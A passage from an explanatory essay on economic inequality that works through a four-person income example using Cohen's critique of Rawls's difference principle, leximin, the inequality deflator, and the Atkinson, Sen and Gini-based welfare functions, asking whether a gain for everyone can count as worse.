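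Many complaints about unequal growth seem to be of this kind. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, describes socialist egalitarians who ask why some people should be badly off when others are so well off. They have no strong opinion about inequality between millionaires and billionaires. They object because the badly off are worse off than anyone needs to be, and equality would lose its appeal for them if it could come only through levelling down. Van Parijs (2021), in *Unjust inequalities*, holds that inequalities are unjust if and only if they result from institutions that give the people with the least real freedom less of it than they could sustainably have under other institutions.

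Whether someone prefers the fairer split, and how strongly, depends on how much priority they give to the worst off. A utilitarian gives them no extra priority and prefers the actual change because it has the larger total, 200. With the square root as f, the fairer split scores 26.5 and the actual change 25.9, but a milder prioritarian would side with the utilitarian. Leximin gives the worst off much more priority. It ranks (12, 12, 12, 12) above the actual change, even though the poorest person gains only one unit and the other three lose 153 between them.

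That is hard to accept, but the prioritarian formula also has an awkward implication. With the square root, giving a hundredth of a unit each to 2,900 people who are already at 120 does more good than raising one person from 10 to 20. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne look for a view that avoids both results. They want a gain for a worst-off person to outweigh losses to any number of the best off if each loss is small enough. They also want a small enough loss to one person to be worth accepting for large enough gains to everyone else.

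They prove that no ranking can do both if it also counts gains for all as improvements, never ranks options in a circle, and gives the same answer when we replace each person with the same number of copies. The result depends on the last condition. Suppose we weight the best-off position by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4 and so on. This formula meets all the other conditions, and it puts (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. With two copies of each person, however, it puts (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. So anyone who favours the worst off has to accept some odd result. But this dispute is about which improvement to choose, since the doubling weights, leximin and prioritarianism all rank the actual change above no change.

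### The difference principle

John Rawls, the philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), made the comparison with other possible arrangements central to his account of economic justice. His difference principle requires that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, a society must adopt the feasible economic system that makes its least advantaged class best off. It may not sacrifice equal basic liberties or fair equality of opportunity to do so. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Difference principle*, add that the principle also ranks below the just savings principle, which covers what each generation owes to later ones.

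Rawls measures people's positions by primary goods, such as income, wealth and powers, which people want whatever else they want, so the four numbers here are incomes. If only two systems are feasible, and they lead to (10, 20, 30, 40) and (11, 24, 45, 120), the difference principle requires the second, more unequal one, even though the richest person gets 80 of the 100 extra units. If a third system would lead to (20, 35, 55, 75), the principle requires that one instead, and a society that stays at (11, 24, 45, 120) is unjust. Whether a given set of incomes is just therefore depends on which other systems were feasible.

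Rawls is less clear about inequalities that make no difference to the worst off. Cohen points out that in many texts Rawls permits only inequalities that help the worst off, while in others, including those where he endorses leximin, he also permits inequalities that do them no harm. On the more restrictive reading, it would be unjust for the richest person's income to rise from 40 to 120 while everyone else's stayed the same, even though this would be a Pareto improvement in income. But this objection would not apply to the four-person example, where the poorest person gains something, unless another system would have given that person more.

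### Cohen's critique of the Pareto argument

One of Rawls's arguments for allowing inequality, as reconstructed by the political philosopher Brian Barry, has two stages (Fisher and McClennen, 2011, *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*). First, the talents people are born with are morally arbitrary, meaning that nobody did anything to deserve them, so the initial distribution should be equal. Second, some unequal distribution would make everyone better off, and it would be irrational to insist on equality when everyone could have more.

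Fisher and McClennen stress that this supports only the most equal of the distributions that make everyone better off than they would be under equality and in which no one could gain more without someone else losing. If one group ended up with eight times as much as another, the fact that both had gained would not be enough to justify the result.

Cohen thinks the two stages undermine each other. His critique involves three distributions between the talented and the untalented. The figures are only illustrative.

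| Distribution | Each untalented person | Each talented person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 10 | 10 |
| Unequal improvement | 12 | 20 |
| Equal improvement | 16 | 16 |

In the unequal improvement, higher pay leads the talented to produce more, and some of the extra output reaches the untalented. In the equal improvement, the talented produce just as much but accept the same pay as everyone else. Both groups are then better off than at the start, and the untalented are better off than under the unequal improvement. If this distribution is possible, insisting on equality isn't irrational, because it doesn't require giving up the gains.

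The usual obstacle is that the talented would produce less at that pay. But talented people who accept the first stage of the argument believe that their talent gives them no claim to a larger share, so they can't consistently hold out for 20. If they do, the untalented may be wise to agree to the unequal improvement, but the outcome is not fully just.

Cohen accepts extra pay for work that is unusually hard or unpleasant. The pay can make up for the burden, and then people's situations are not really unequal overall. He objects to high pay for talented people who would live perfectly well without it.

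In his 1991 lectures, Cohen applies a similar criticism to a real case. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, the British finance minister, cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Supporters of the lower rate argued that it led talented people to produce more and so made the worst off better off. Cohen doesn't dispute those claims, but he points out that the talented rich make them true by deciding to work less when the rate is higher. He compares this to a kidnapper who argues that the family ought to pay because the hostage's safety should come first. Paying may be the family's best option, but the kidnapper can hardly use that to justify his demand, because he created the danger.

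This leads Cohen to two readings of the difference principle. On the strict reading, an inequality is necessary only if the worst off would do worse without it whatever people chose to do. On the lax reading, an inequality is necessary if the worst off would do worse without it, given the pay people demand. Cohen argues that people who believed in the difference principle and applied it to their own lives would follow the strict reading. He imagines a doctor who could get £40,000 for a hospital post, although the needs and burdens of the job justify only about £15,000. By taking the lower salary, the doctor would free £25,000 for other people.

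He suspects that few inequalities would survive the strict reading. Suppose a public hospital sells better care to rich patients and spends some of the revenue on improving treatment for everyone. Poor patients gain, but only because incomes were already unequal enough for some people to afford the fees. The further back we trace an inequality, the more often we find that someone's choice ruled out a better option for the worst off.

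Cohen also defends poor people who turn down a gain on such terms. It would be irrational to refuse to walk around a mountain out of anger at it, but the rich, unlike a mountain, can be asked to justify themselves. He adds that how well off people are does not depend only on money, and that they can rationally care about more than how well off they are. Workers, for example, sometimes stay on strike for longer than the extra wages could ever repay.

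These reasons have different implications for the Pareto principle. If giving in would cost the poor their self-respect, they may not be better off, in which case the principle doesn't apply. If they would be better off but refuse to cooperate with something unfair, they have a reason for refusing, but that doesn't show that the outcome they turned down was worse. Fisher and McClennen treat the Pareto principle as a matter of individual rationality, so that anyone who would be better off in an outcome ought to prefer it. That is convincing only if people ought to care about nothing except how well off they are, which Cohen gives good reasons to doubt.

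### Must the talented accept equal pay?

*Cohen's Critique of Rawls* (1998) grants that justice condemns unbridled egoism, but denies that this would end incentive payments. Many talented people who care about justice might still be unwilling to use their most productive skills without unequal pay. For instance, a surgeon might want the extra money to look after a disabled brother, and without it choose easier work closer to home. Such people give justice due weight without devoting their whole working lives to it.

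This seems right up to a point, and Cohen doesn't deny that people may give some weight to their own interests. But he observes that a reasonable balance between those interests and the claims of others need not match what the market will pay. The surgeon's reasons might justify an extra £10,000 without justifying an extra £100,000.

Barry anticipated Cohen's objection in 1989. He argued on Rawls's behalf that freedom to choose one's occupation is a basic liberty, which takes priority over the difference principle, and that only "some combination of coercion and moral suasion" could keep the talented in their most productive jobs at ordinary pay. As *Solving which trilemma?* describes the debate, a society apparently can't have equality, Pareto efficiency and free choice of occupation all at once. Rawls gives up some equality. Cohen thinks we can have all three if people have an egalitarian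 ethos, meaning that they want their own choices about work and pay to be fair to the worst off. *Socialism Does Not Require an Egalitarian Ethos* questions their shared assumption that a free society can't combine equality with efficiency unless people have such an ethos.

Cohen asks what a just person would do with the freedom to choose, which is compatible with Barry's correct point that the state shouldn't force anyone to be a doctor. Telling people that they are asking for too much is moral persuasion rather than coercion, and it's hard to see why it should be objectionable. Still, a government has to set taxes for the people it actually has. If the person who could produce most of the extra output would stay at home, Cohen's critique gives the government no reason to expect (20, 35, 55, 75).

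Fisher and McClennen also reply that if the equal improvement is feasible, there must be a further distribution in which the talented have more and the untalented have no less, such as 18 for the talented and 16 for the untalented, so equality is still inefficient. But if the talented would produce the extra two units only for higher pay, the objection about holding out applies again. Cohen anticipated such a distribution and answered that it would be possible only where the inequality doesn't depend on anyone's will. If so, far less inequality is justified than Rawls and Barry suppose.

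The philosopher Patrick Shaw thinks Cohen still has a problem judging the move from the equal start to the unequal improvement, and Fisher and McClennen agree. The move is a change for the better by the Pareto principle, but it seems to be a change for the worse if justice requires equality. This is a fair objection to someone who thinks equality is always more just, but not to someone who ranks the three distributions by leximin. Leximin ranks the unequal improvement, whose minimum is 12, above the start, whose minimum is 10. The talented can still be at fault for making the unequal improvement the best that anyone can get, since the third distribution has a minimum of 16.

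### What would the fairer split cost?

Going from (11, 24, 45, 120) to (20, 35, 55, 75) takes 45 units from the richest person and gives the others only 30 in total. The remaining third is lost, perhaps because high taxes discourage work. If the losses were large enough, no fairer split would leave the poorest person with more than 11, and there would be no leximin objection to the actual change.

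Economists have long tried to assess changes without deciding how much each person's gains should count. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed compensation tests, on which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do compensate them. A move from (20, 35, 55, 75) to (11, 24, 45, 120) gives the richest person 45 more units and takes a total of 30 from the others. The richest person could hand over 30 and still be 15 ahead, so the move passes.

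But that assumes nothing is lost in the transfer. If a third of every transfer is lost, the richest person has to give up 45 units to deliver 30, which returns everyone to (20, 35, 55, 75) with nothing left over. Hicks recognised that such losses should count. In *The Inequality Deflator*, Hendren (2014) works out how to count them when the compensation has to go through the income tax.

The deflator gives each income level a weight, which is the amount the government could spread equally over everyone by adjusting taxes if someone at that level received an extra dollar. The weight differs from 1 because people respond to taxes. Studies of top earners suggest that a tax cut worth $1 to them costs the government only 50 to 75 cents, because lower rates lead them to report more taxable income. Giving low earners an extra dollar through the earned income tax credit, an American subsidy, costs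 the government about $1.14. The government can therefore turn an extra dollar for the rich into only 44 to 66 cents for the poor, but an extra dollar for the poor into $1.52 to $2.28 for the rich.

Using American tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimates that the deflator falls from 1.15 near the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.6 at the 98th percentile. The deflator doesn't depend on sympathy for the poor. Even someone who cared only about the rich would have reason to want extra income to go to the poor first, because it could then pay for a larger tax cut at the top.

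Mean household income in the United States rose by about $18,300 between 1980 and 2012, after adjusting for prices. Applying the inequality deflator reduces this to about $15,000, which is roughly how much every household could have gained if the tax system had spread the growth equally. The difference is a substantial cost, about $400 billion across all households, but more than four fifths of the growth remains.

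As a rough illustration, suppose the government in the four-person example takes back 8 units, a tenth of the richest person's gain. At a deflator of 0.6, it could share out 4.8 units equally, or 1.2 each, which would raise the poorest person's gain from 1 unit to 2.2. We can't extend this calculation to the whole gain, because the deflator holds only for small changes to existing taxes. But it suggests that the poorest person could have gained more than 1 unit, even after allowing for losses.

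Like the prioritarian's function, Hendren's weights are positive at every level of income, so they always count a gain for everyone as an improvement. But they measure what the government could do for the worst off, and a possible transfer doesn't help the poor unless the government makes it. Cohen would also object to how the weights are derived. Extra income at the top has a low weight partly because rich people choose to earn or report less when taxes rise. The deflator treats those choices as fixed, as a tax authority has to, so it measures the cost of redistribution given how people actually behave. On Cohen's strict reading of the difference principle, that cost is itself partly an injustice.

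### Can equality count for more without levelling down?

Leximin gives no weight to equality as such. If two outcomes differ only in the richest person's position, it favours the one in which that person is further ahead. *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2004) examines a compromise that gives equality more weight. Paretian egalitarians promote equality except where doing so conflicts with the Pareto principle, so they never reject a gain for all.

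Given some widely accepted assumptions, Tungodden and Vallentyne show that certain forms of Paretian egalitarianism are incoherent, and that the coherent ones share leximin's exclusive focus on the worst off. A simple version of the view shows how this can happen. On this version, one outcome is better than another if people are at least as well off in every position, counting from the bottom, and better off in some. If neither outcome is better in this way, the more equal one is better.

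We can compare (11, 12, 13, 14) with (10, 100, 100, 100) by adding a third outcome in which everyone is at 10.5. Everyone has more in (11, 12, 13, 14) than in the third outcome, so (11, 12, 13, 14) is better. The third outcome is in turn better than (10, 100, 100, 100), because it is perfectly equal and neither of the two is higher for everyone. So (11, 12, 13, 14) is better than (10, 100, 100, 100), although three people would have far less. We can always find an equal outcome between two different minimums, so whenever the minimums differ, the outcome with the higher minimum is better, as it is under maximin.

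That result is surprising, and the rule is also inconsistent. Compare (10, 12, 12, 12) with (11, 11, 100, 1,000). By the argument just given, the second is better because its minimum is higher. But neither is higher at every position, and the first is much more equal on any ordinary measure, so the rule also ranks the first as better. To avoid the contradiction, we would have to say that (11, 11, 100, 1,000) is more equal.

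Tungodden and Vallentyne suggest giving up an assumption called contraction consistency. It requires that if an option is among the best on a list, it is still among the best when we remove other options. Without this assumption, a Paretian egalitarian can choose in two steps, first crossing out every option that is worse for everyone than some other option on the list, then picking the most equal of those that remain.

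Suppose the options are (10, 12, 12, 12), (11, 11, 100, 1,000) and 10.5 for everyone. The second rules out the third because it gives everyone more, and (10, 12, 12, 12) is the more equal of the two that remain. If we remove (11, 11, 100, 1,000), which the rule didn't select anyway, nothing rules out 10.5 for everyone, and the rule selects that instead. It is strange for a choice between two options to depend on a third that won't be chosen. A defender can reply that settling for 10.5 each was wasteful when everyone could have had more, but isn't wasteful once that is no longer possible.

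In the four-person example, the two-step rule gives the same answers as leximin. It eliminates (10, 20, 30, 40) because everyone does better under either of the other options, then selects (20, 35, 55, 75) over (11, 24, 45, 120) as the more equal. If (20, 35, 55, 75) is not available, the rule selects the actual change, (11, 24, 45, 120).

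## How do inequality-averse welfare functions score the change?

Judgements about equality can form a cycle if we compare distributions one pair at a time. Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, gives an example with two people. The distribution (6, 6) may seem better than (5, 9) because it is equal. (6, 7) seems better than (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses. But (5, 9) may seem better than (6, 7), since neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total.

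Economists avoid such circles by using a social welfare function, a formula that turns a distribution of income or well-being into one number. Its inequality aversion is how strongly it favours a more equal distribution of the same total. Two well-known functions, from the economists Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen, both give the four-person example a higher score than the starting point, as does every other function that rises whenever someone gains. A few published functions lack that property, one of them by design.

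### Atkinson's equivalent income

Atkinson defined the equally-distributed equivalent income as the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. Someone who thinks incomes of 10 and 40 are exactly as good as 20 each would give up 5 of the mean income of 25 for the sake of equality. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) credits Atkinson's 1970 paper with basing the measurement of inequality on explicit value judgements, which he attributed to a hypothetical independent judge. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but according to Aaberge et al. (2017), Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his article.

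The formula for n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ is

equivalent income = [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1 ÷ (1−ε))

where ε is the degree of inequality aversion. An extra unit for someone with income x counts in proportion to 1 ÷ x^ε. When ε is 0, every unit counts equally and the equivalent income is just the mean. When ε is 2, a unit for someone with 10 counts sixteen times as much as a unit for someone with 40, and the equivalent income is the harmonic mean. As ε grows without limit, the equivalent income approaches the lowest income, as in maximin.

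The formula doesn't work when ε is exactly 1, so the geometric mean replaces it. The geometric mean ranks distributions the same way as the sum of the logarithms of people's incomes. *Pareto's Revenge* (Kanbur 2005) uses this sum to illustrate how economists weigh gains against losses. In this sum, a small change in someone's income counts in inverse proportion to that income, so a unit for someone with 10 counts four times as much as a unit for someone with 40.

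When applied to well-being instead of income, Atkinson's function is a version of the prioritarian formula that gives its result in the same units as the original figures. The table shows its scores, along with those for the fairer split of (20, 35, 55, 75).

| Inequality aversion | Start | Four-person example | Fairer split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 25 | 50 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
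| 1 (geometric mean) | 22.1 | 34.6 | 41.2 |
| 2 (harmonic mean) | 19.2 | 24.5 | 36.3 |
| No limit (lowest level) | 10 | 11 | 20 |

The score rises in every row, but by less as inequality aversion increases. The mean doubles, while the geometric mean rises by 56 per cent, the harmonic mean by 28 per cent and the lowest level by 10 per cent. Whether the fairer split scores higher than the actual change depends on the parameter, and the ranking switches at about a third.

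### How averse is the public?

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting points on a scale from 0 to 10. With a rise from 2 to 3 valued at 100, the median answer was 72 for a rise from 5 to 6 and 49 for a rise from 9 to 10. These answers fit a parameter of 0.48, so the public's function is roughly the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction.

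If the numbers in the example stand for well-being, a parameter of 0.48 ranks the fairer split above the actual change. But estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In studies of income, researchers who ask whether to take money from a richer person and give some of it to a poorer one usually find parameters between 0.1 and 0.5, a range that includes a third. Researchers who ask people to choose between whole societies find values from 1 to over 3. In Layard and Oparina's own survey, the fifth of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them showed no aversion to inequality, while those who found the questions clearer had parameters above 0.6. The public's real aversion may therefore be higher than 0.48.

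An inequality-aversion parameter also means something different when it applies to income than when it applies to well-being. Economists usually explain aversion to income inequality by saying that an extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one, and someone can believe that while caring only about total well-being.

These estimates don't show whether the public thinks a gain for everyone can make things worse. Layard and Oparina's respondents moved a dial between 0 ("not at all important") and 100, so they couldn't say that it was bad for very satisfied people to become even more satisfied. Respondents chose 0 in 353 of some 14,500 answers, and we can't tell how many of those answers would have been negative if the dial had allowed it.

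### Sen's function

Sen proposed multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. In the example, this gives 25 × 0.75 = 18.75 at the start and 50 × 0.565 = 28.25 afterwards. Grün and Klasen (2003) note in *Growth, Income Distribution, and Well-Being* that Atkinson's function has the same form, with his own inequality index in place of the Gini. This index is the proportion of the mean that society could give up in exchange for equality without losing welfare. At a parameter of 1, it rises from 0.11 to 0.31 in the example, which is too little to outweigh the doubling of the mean.

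Sen's function has a simple interpretation. Pick a person at random, then pick again from the whole group, so that you may get the same person twice. Write down the lower of the two incomes. The average over all possible picks is Sen's measure. With four people there are 16 possible pairs of picks, and the poorest person's income is the lower one (or the only one) in 7 of them. The second-poorest person's income is the lower one in 5, the third's in 3, and the richest person's in only 1, when we pick that person both times. So for four people in order of income, Sen's function is

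(7 × poorest + 5 × second + 3 × third + 1 × richest) ÷ 16

This is (70 + 100 + 90 + 40) ÷ 16 = 18.75 before the change and (77 + 120 + 135 + 120) ÷ 16 = 28.25 after it.

The weights in Sen's function depend on people's ranks, not on how much they have. Under Atkinson's function, an extra unit for someone with 30 adds the same amount to the sum inside the brackets whatever others have. Under Sen's, it counts three times as much if that person is the third-poorest of four as it would if they were the richest. Sen's function is therefore closer to telic egalitarianism, which is about how people fare compared with one another, than to prioritarianism. It also breaks Wei's circle. For two people, the weights are 3/4 for the poorer and 1/4 for the richer, so (5, 9) and (6, 6) both score 6, and (6, 7) scores 6.25.

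### Why a gain for everyone always scores higher

We can use generalised Lorenz curves to judge the four-person example without choosing between Atkinson's and Sen's functions. An ordinary Lorenz curve shows what share of total income goes to the poorest quarter of people, the poorest half, and so on. A generalised Lorenz curve multiplies these shares by the mean, so it depends on the size of the total as well as how people divide it. Each point on the curve is a running total of incomes, added from the poorest upwards, divided by the total number of people.

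| | Share of total, start | Share of total, after | Generalised, start | Generalised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest person | 10% | 5.5% | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Poorest two | 30% | 17.5% | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Poorest three | 60% | 40% | 15 | 20 |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 25 | 50 |

The ordinary curve falls at every point before the last, so relative inequality has clearly risen. The generalised curve rises at every point, so the new distribution has generalised Lorenz dominance over the old one, which means that its generalised curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. Anthony Shorrocks proved in 1983 that one distribution's generalised curve is nowhere lower than another's if and only if its average value of f(income) is at least as high for every increasing, concave f. (Nanak Kakwani published the same result in 1984.) This covers Atkinson's function at every level of inequality aversion.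 It also covers Sen's, because his measure is twice the area under the generalised curve, as the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* points out.

A gain for everyone always passes this test, even if it changes who is poorer than whom. The two people who are poorest after the change both had less before it, so their combined income has risen. Their old combined income was at least as high as that of the two people who were poorest then, since no pair had less. The poorest two therefore have a higher total after the change than the poorest two had before it. The same reasoning works for any number of people, so it holds at every point on the curve.

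A gain for everyone passes a stricter test than generalised Lorenz dominance, because income rises at every rank. Any function that increases with each person's income scores the result higher, whether or not it is averse to inequality. Generalised Lorenz dominance is more useful when someone loses. A change from (10, 20, 30, 40) to (15, 20, 30, 38) takes 2 units from the richest person, but the generalised curve rises throughout. Generalised Lorenz dominance can't rank the fairer split against the actual change, because the fairer split's curve is higher for the poorest one, two and three people but lower for all four.

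### Functions that score the change lower

Suppose we multiply the Gini by some number k before subtracting it from 1:

score = mean × (1 − k × Gini)

When k is 1, this is Sen's function. When k is 2, the score falls from 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 to 50 × 0.13 = 6.5, so the four-person change makes things worse. Since the mean times the Gini is the absolute Gini, the score is 25 − 6.25k before the change and 50 − 21.75k after it. The change lowers the score if k is more than 25 ÷ 15.5, or about 1.61.

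Functions of this kind can be derived from axioms. *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off* (Ben Porath and Gilboa, 1994) starts from a policymaker who ranks distributions with the same total income by their Gini. Its axioms extend this ranking to distributions with different totals, using a linear combination of total income and the Gini. The formula above has this form if we use the absolute Gini.

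To see when the score penalises someone's gain, suppose only the richest of n people gains, by an amount d. The mean rises by d ÷ n. The richest person moves d further ahead of each of the n − 1 others, so the sum of the gaps between pairs rises by (n − 1)d. The absolute Gini is that sum divided by n², so the score changes by

d ÷ n − k(n − 1)d ÷ n² = (d ÷ n) × (1 − k(n − 1) ÷ n)

This is negative if k is more than n ÷ (n − 1). The limit is 4/3 for four people, 1.01 for 101 people, and almost exactly 1 for a country of millions. This is the same condition as the limit of a half on the weight of the average gap between pairs, discussed with Gustafsson's argument. Sen's function therefore gives the Gini the largest weight that never counts anyone's gain as a loss, whatever the size of the population.

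If k is between about 1.39 and 1.61, the four-person change raises the score, but the score would have risen more if the richest person had gained nothing. With k at 1.5, the score rises from 15.6 to 17.4, but it would have reached 18.9 if the richest person had stayed at 40. The lower limit is slightly above 4/3 because someone who stayed at 40 would no longer be the richest once the third person reached 45. When k is above 4/3, some changes that raise everyone's consumption also lower the score. If the richest person gains one unit and each of the others gains a thousandth of a unit, the others' gains can be too small to make up for the wider gaps.

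Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, checked several published formulas that combine the mean with the Gini. They found that the logarithm of the mean, minus the Gini, and the mean divided by 1 + Gini both always rise when someone gains. A function associated with the economists John Chipman and Camilo Dagum divides Sen's measure by 1 + Gini, so it penalises inequality twice and can fall when someone gains. In their example, three people have incomes of 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500. If the richest person's income rises to 4,600 and nothing else changes, the score falls from 3,579 to 3,572.

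In the four-person example, the Chipman-Dagum score rises from 15 to 19.7. But when only the richest person gains, the score can fall or rise depending on the size of the gain. If that person goes from 40 to 41, the score falls from 15 to 14.99, but if they go from 40 to 120, it rises to 16.1. There is no obvious moral reason why a gain of 1 should be bad and a gain of 80 good, so this looks like an accident of the formula.

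The economist Oded Stark, by contrast, wants a function that can fall when top incomes rise. Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient into a Well-Behaved Social Welfare Function*, finds it worrying that any increase in the top income raises Sen's measure. His alternative is

(1 − b) × total income − b × stress

where stress is the sum of the gaps between pairs divided by the number of people, and b is the weight a population gives to stress. For two people, a gain to the richer one lowers the score if b is more than 2/3. This function ranks distributions of a fixed population in the same way as mean × (1 − k × Gini), with k equal to b ÷ (1 − b). A weight of 2/3 corresponds to a k of 2, which is exactly n ÷ (n − 1) for two people. In a large population the critical weight is just over a half.

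Stark subtracts stress because he thinks people suffer when they compare themselves with someone richer. If he is right, some of the poorer people in the example may have lower well-being after the change, so a lower score needn't conflict with the Pareto principle. But if the numbers already measure well-being, they include any suffering from comparisons, and subtracting stress would count that suffering twice.

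Stark also proposes a version that uses the logarithms of total income and stress. A serious problem with this version is that the score grows without limit as incomes approach equality. Any unequal distribution in which everyone is rich therefore ranks below some nearly equal distribution in which everyone is destitute.

### Does disliking a higher Gini mean disliking gains to the rich?

Feldstein claims that treating every rise in the Gini as bad news gives gains to the rich a negative value. This is true if we rank distributions by the Gini alone, and it also applies to gains for many people who aren't rich. In a large population, extra income raises the Gini if it goes to anyone more than (1 + Gini) ÷ 2 of the way up the income distribution. With a Gini of 0.4, that means anyone in the top 30 per cent, which in many countries would include plenty of teachers and nurses.

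Ranking by the Gini alone can also favour making everyone worse off. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this warning to engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources such as grid capacity. They compare an allocation that imposes burdens of 1 and 2 on two people with one that imposes a burden of 3 on each. The Gini is 1/6 for the first and zero for the second, so a system that minimised the Gini would choose the second, although it is worse for both people.

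But someone can regard inequality as bad without ranking by the Gini alone. In Sen's function, a higher Gini always lowers the score if the mean stays the same, yet the score rises if only the richest person's income goes up. Feldstein's claim depends on what we hold fixed. If everyone else's income stays the same, the Gini can rise because a rich person gains, as in his story of the magic bird. If the mean stays the same, a higher Gini means somebody has lost, and one can object to that without thinking that gains to the rich are bad.

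However, Sen's function gives very little weight to the richest. In a large population, an extra dollar for someone at the 80th percentile counts 40% as much as a dollar spread equally over everyone. At the 99th percentile it counts 2% as much, and for the very richest person it counts for almost nothing. Sen's function therefore gives Feldstein's magic bird a positive score, but a much lower one than it would give a bird that visited everyone.

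Feldstein's claim is true of anyone whose function has a k noticeably above 1. When k is 2, for example, a large population's score falls whenever someone in the top quarter gains and no one else does. People who use such a function can't reply to Feldstein that they merely give less weight to gains at the top.

Some measures also give these gains no weight. Kanbur describes a family of poverty indices that add up how far poor people fall short of a poverty line. If the line in the four-person example is 25, the shortfalls go from 15 and 5 to 14 and 1, and the gains of the two richest people don't affect the index. Feldstein wants policy to target poverty instead of inequality, but he also thinks a windfall to well-off magazine subscribers is good. A poverty index implies that the windfall is neither good nor bad.

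### Inequality aversion that changes with welfare

If every income is multiplied by the same number, the scores from Atkinson's and Sen's functions are multiplied by that number too. Under either function, the share of total income worth giving up for equality is therefore the same in a rich society as in a poor one with the same relative incomes. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) develops functions without this restriction, in which the priority given to the worst off depends on the level of welfare.

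Their main example is medical triage. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a disaster they often switch to those most likely to survive. This suggests that inequality is easier to justify when things are going badly. For incomes, the opposite may be more plausible. Echenique and colleagues suggest it may be worth giving up $20,000 of total income to move two people from $95,000 and $25,000 to $50,000 each, because this keeps the second person well above poverty. If all the incomes were twice as high, nobody would be near poverty and the sacrifice might not be worthwhile.

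If a welfare function's standard changes with the level of welfare, it could score a gain for everyone as a loss. Suppose a function uses mean consumption when the mean is below 40 and the lowest person's consumption when the mean is above 40. In the four-person example, the score would fall from 25 to 11 because growth pushes the mean past 40 and triggers the stricter standard.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring each score to be consistent with the standard that produced it. They show why this matters with an example in which doctors can give a ventilator to one of two patients. It would raise the weaker patient's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2, or the stronger patient's from 0.5 to 1. The doctors measure welfare by the average chance of survival in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and by the lowest chance otherwise. If they use the average, they treat the stronger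 patient and welfare is 0.55, so there is no crisis and they should have used the lowest chance. If they use the lowest chance, they treat the weaker patient and welfare is 0.2, so there is a crisis and they should have used the average.

One way to satisfy the requirement is to let the standard change gradually. For example, let the score v be a mixture of the mean and the lowest level:

v = (1 − r) × mean + r × lowest

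The weight r on the lowest level depends on v itself, so we have to solve the equation for v. If r is v ÷ 200, the priority for the worst off increases with welfare. The score in the four-person example then rises from 23.3 to 41.8, although r also rises, from 0.12 to 0.21. If r is 1 − v ÷ 200, this priority decreases with welfare, and the score rises from 10.8 to 13.7.

A gain for everyone can't lower the score of any function in either family. In the family where priority for the worst off increases with welfare, if everyone gained but the score fell, the worst off would get less priority. Reducing that priority never lowers a distribution's score, and everyone also has more, so the score would have to be at least as high as before. This contradicts the assumption that it fell.

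When priority for the worst off decreases with welfare, a falling score would bring a stricter standard, so the proof has to be different. More than one score might be consistent with its own standard, and Echenique and colleagues take the lowest. For every level below the old score, that level's standard gave the old distribution a value above the level. The same standard gives the new distribution, in which everyone has gained, at least as high a value, so none of those levels can be the new score.

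In both families, a gain for everyone must raise the score, although a gain for the richest person alone may leave it unchanged, as under maximin. These functions can therefore change how much a gain for everyone is worth, but not whether it is an improvement.

### Does this beg the question against egalitarians?

Echenique and colleagues list respect for gains among their axioms, and Hall and colleagues treat it as a minimal requirement for any reasonable ranking. Atkinson's function satisfies it because an extra unit always has a positive weight. Parfit's Strong egalitarians reject it because they think that added inequality can outweigh gains for everyone. These functions are built on the assumption that Strong egalitarians are wrong, so their higher scores for the four-person example are not independent evidence against that view. Amiel and Cowell acknowledge that respect for gains "does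 not enjoy universal support".

Still, the functions show that someone can care a great deal about inequality without rejecting a gain for all. Such a gain raises the score however high we set Atkinson's parameter. Strong egalitarians therefore can't defend their view just by saying they care more about inequality than other people do. They have to explain why someone's gain can count against an outcome.

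We can show this by making the four-person change one person at a time. With k at 2, the score starts at 12.5. It rises to 13.1 when the poorest person goes from 10 to 11, to 14.6 when the next goes from 20 to 24, and to 15.3 when the third goes from 30 to 45. It then drops to 6.5 when the richest person goes from 40 to 120. With or without the Gini, if the whole change is worse and the ranking has no cycles, at least one of the four steps must be worse. Anyone who rejects the change therefore has to accept that a step in which one person gains and nobody loses can be bad. Strong egalitarians may accept this, particularly for the last step.

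Moderate egalitarians, who think the change is worse in one respect but better overall, can accept Sen's function as it stands. The equality factor, 1 minus the Gini, falls from 0.75 to 0.565, but the mean doubles, so the score rises. People can use the function whether they think equality matters in itself or only because inequality usually means that someone has little.

Some people also distrust the Pareto principle because they associate it with defending the status quo. Kanbur disliked it as a student for this reason, and recalls Sen saying that a society "can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting". A society is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing, which may be true when one person owns nearly everything. But Sen was objecting to treating Pareto improvements as the only improvements. His own welfare function counts every gain as good, as well as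 a transfer from a billionaire to a pauper.

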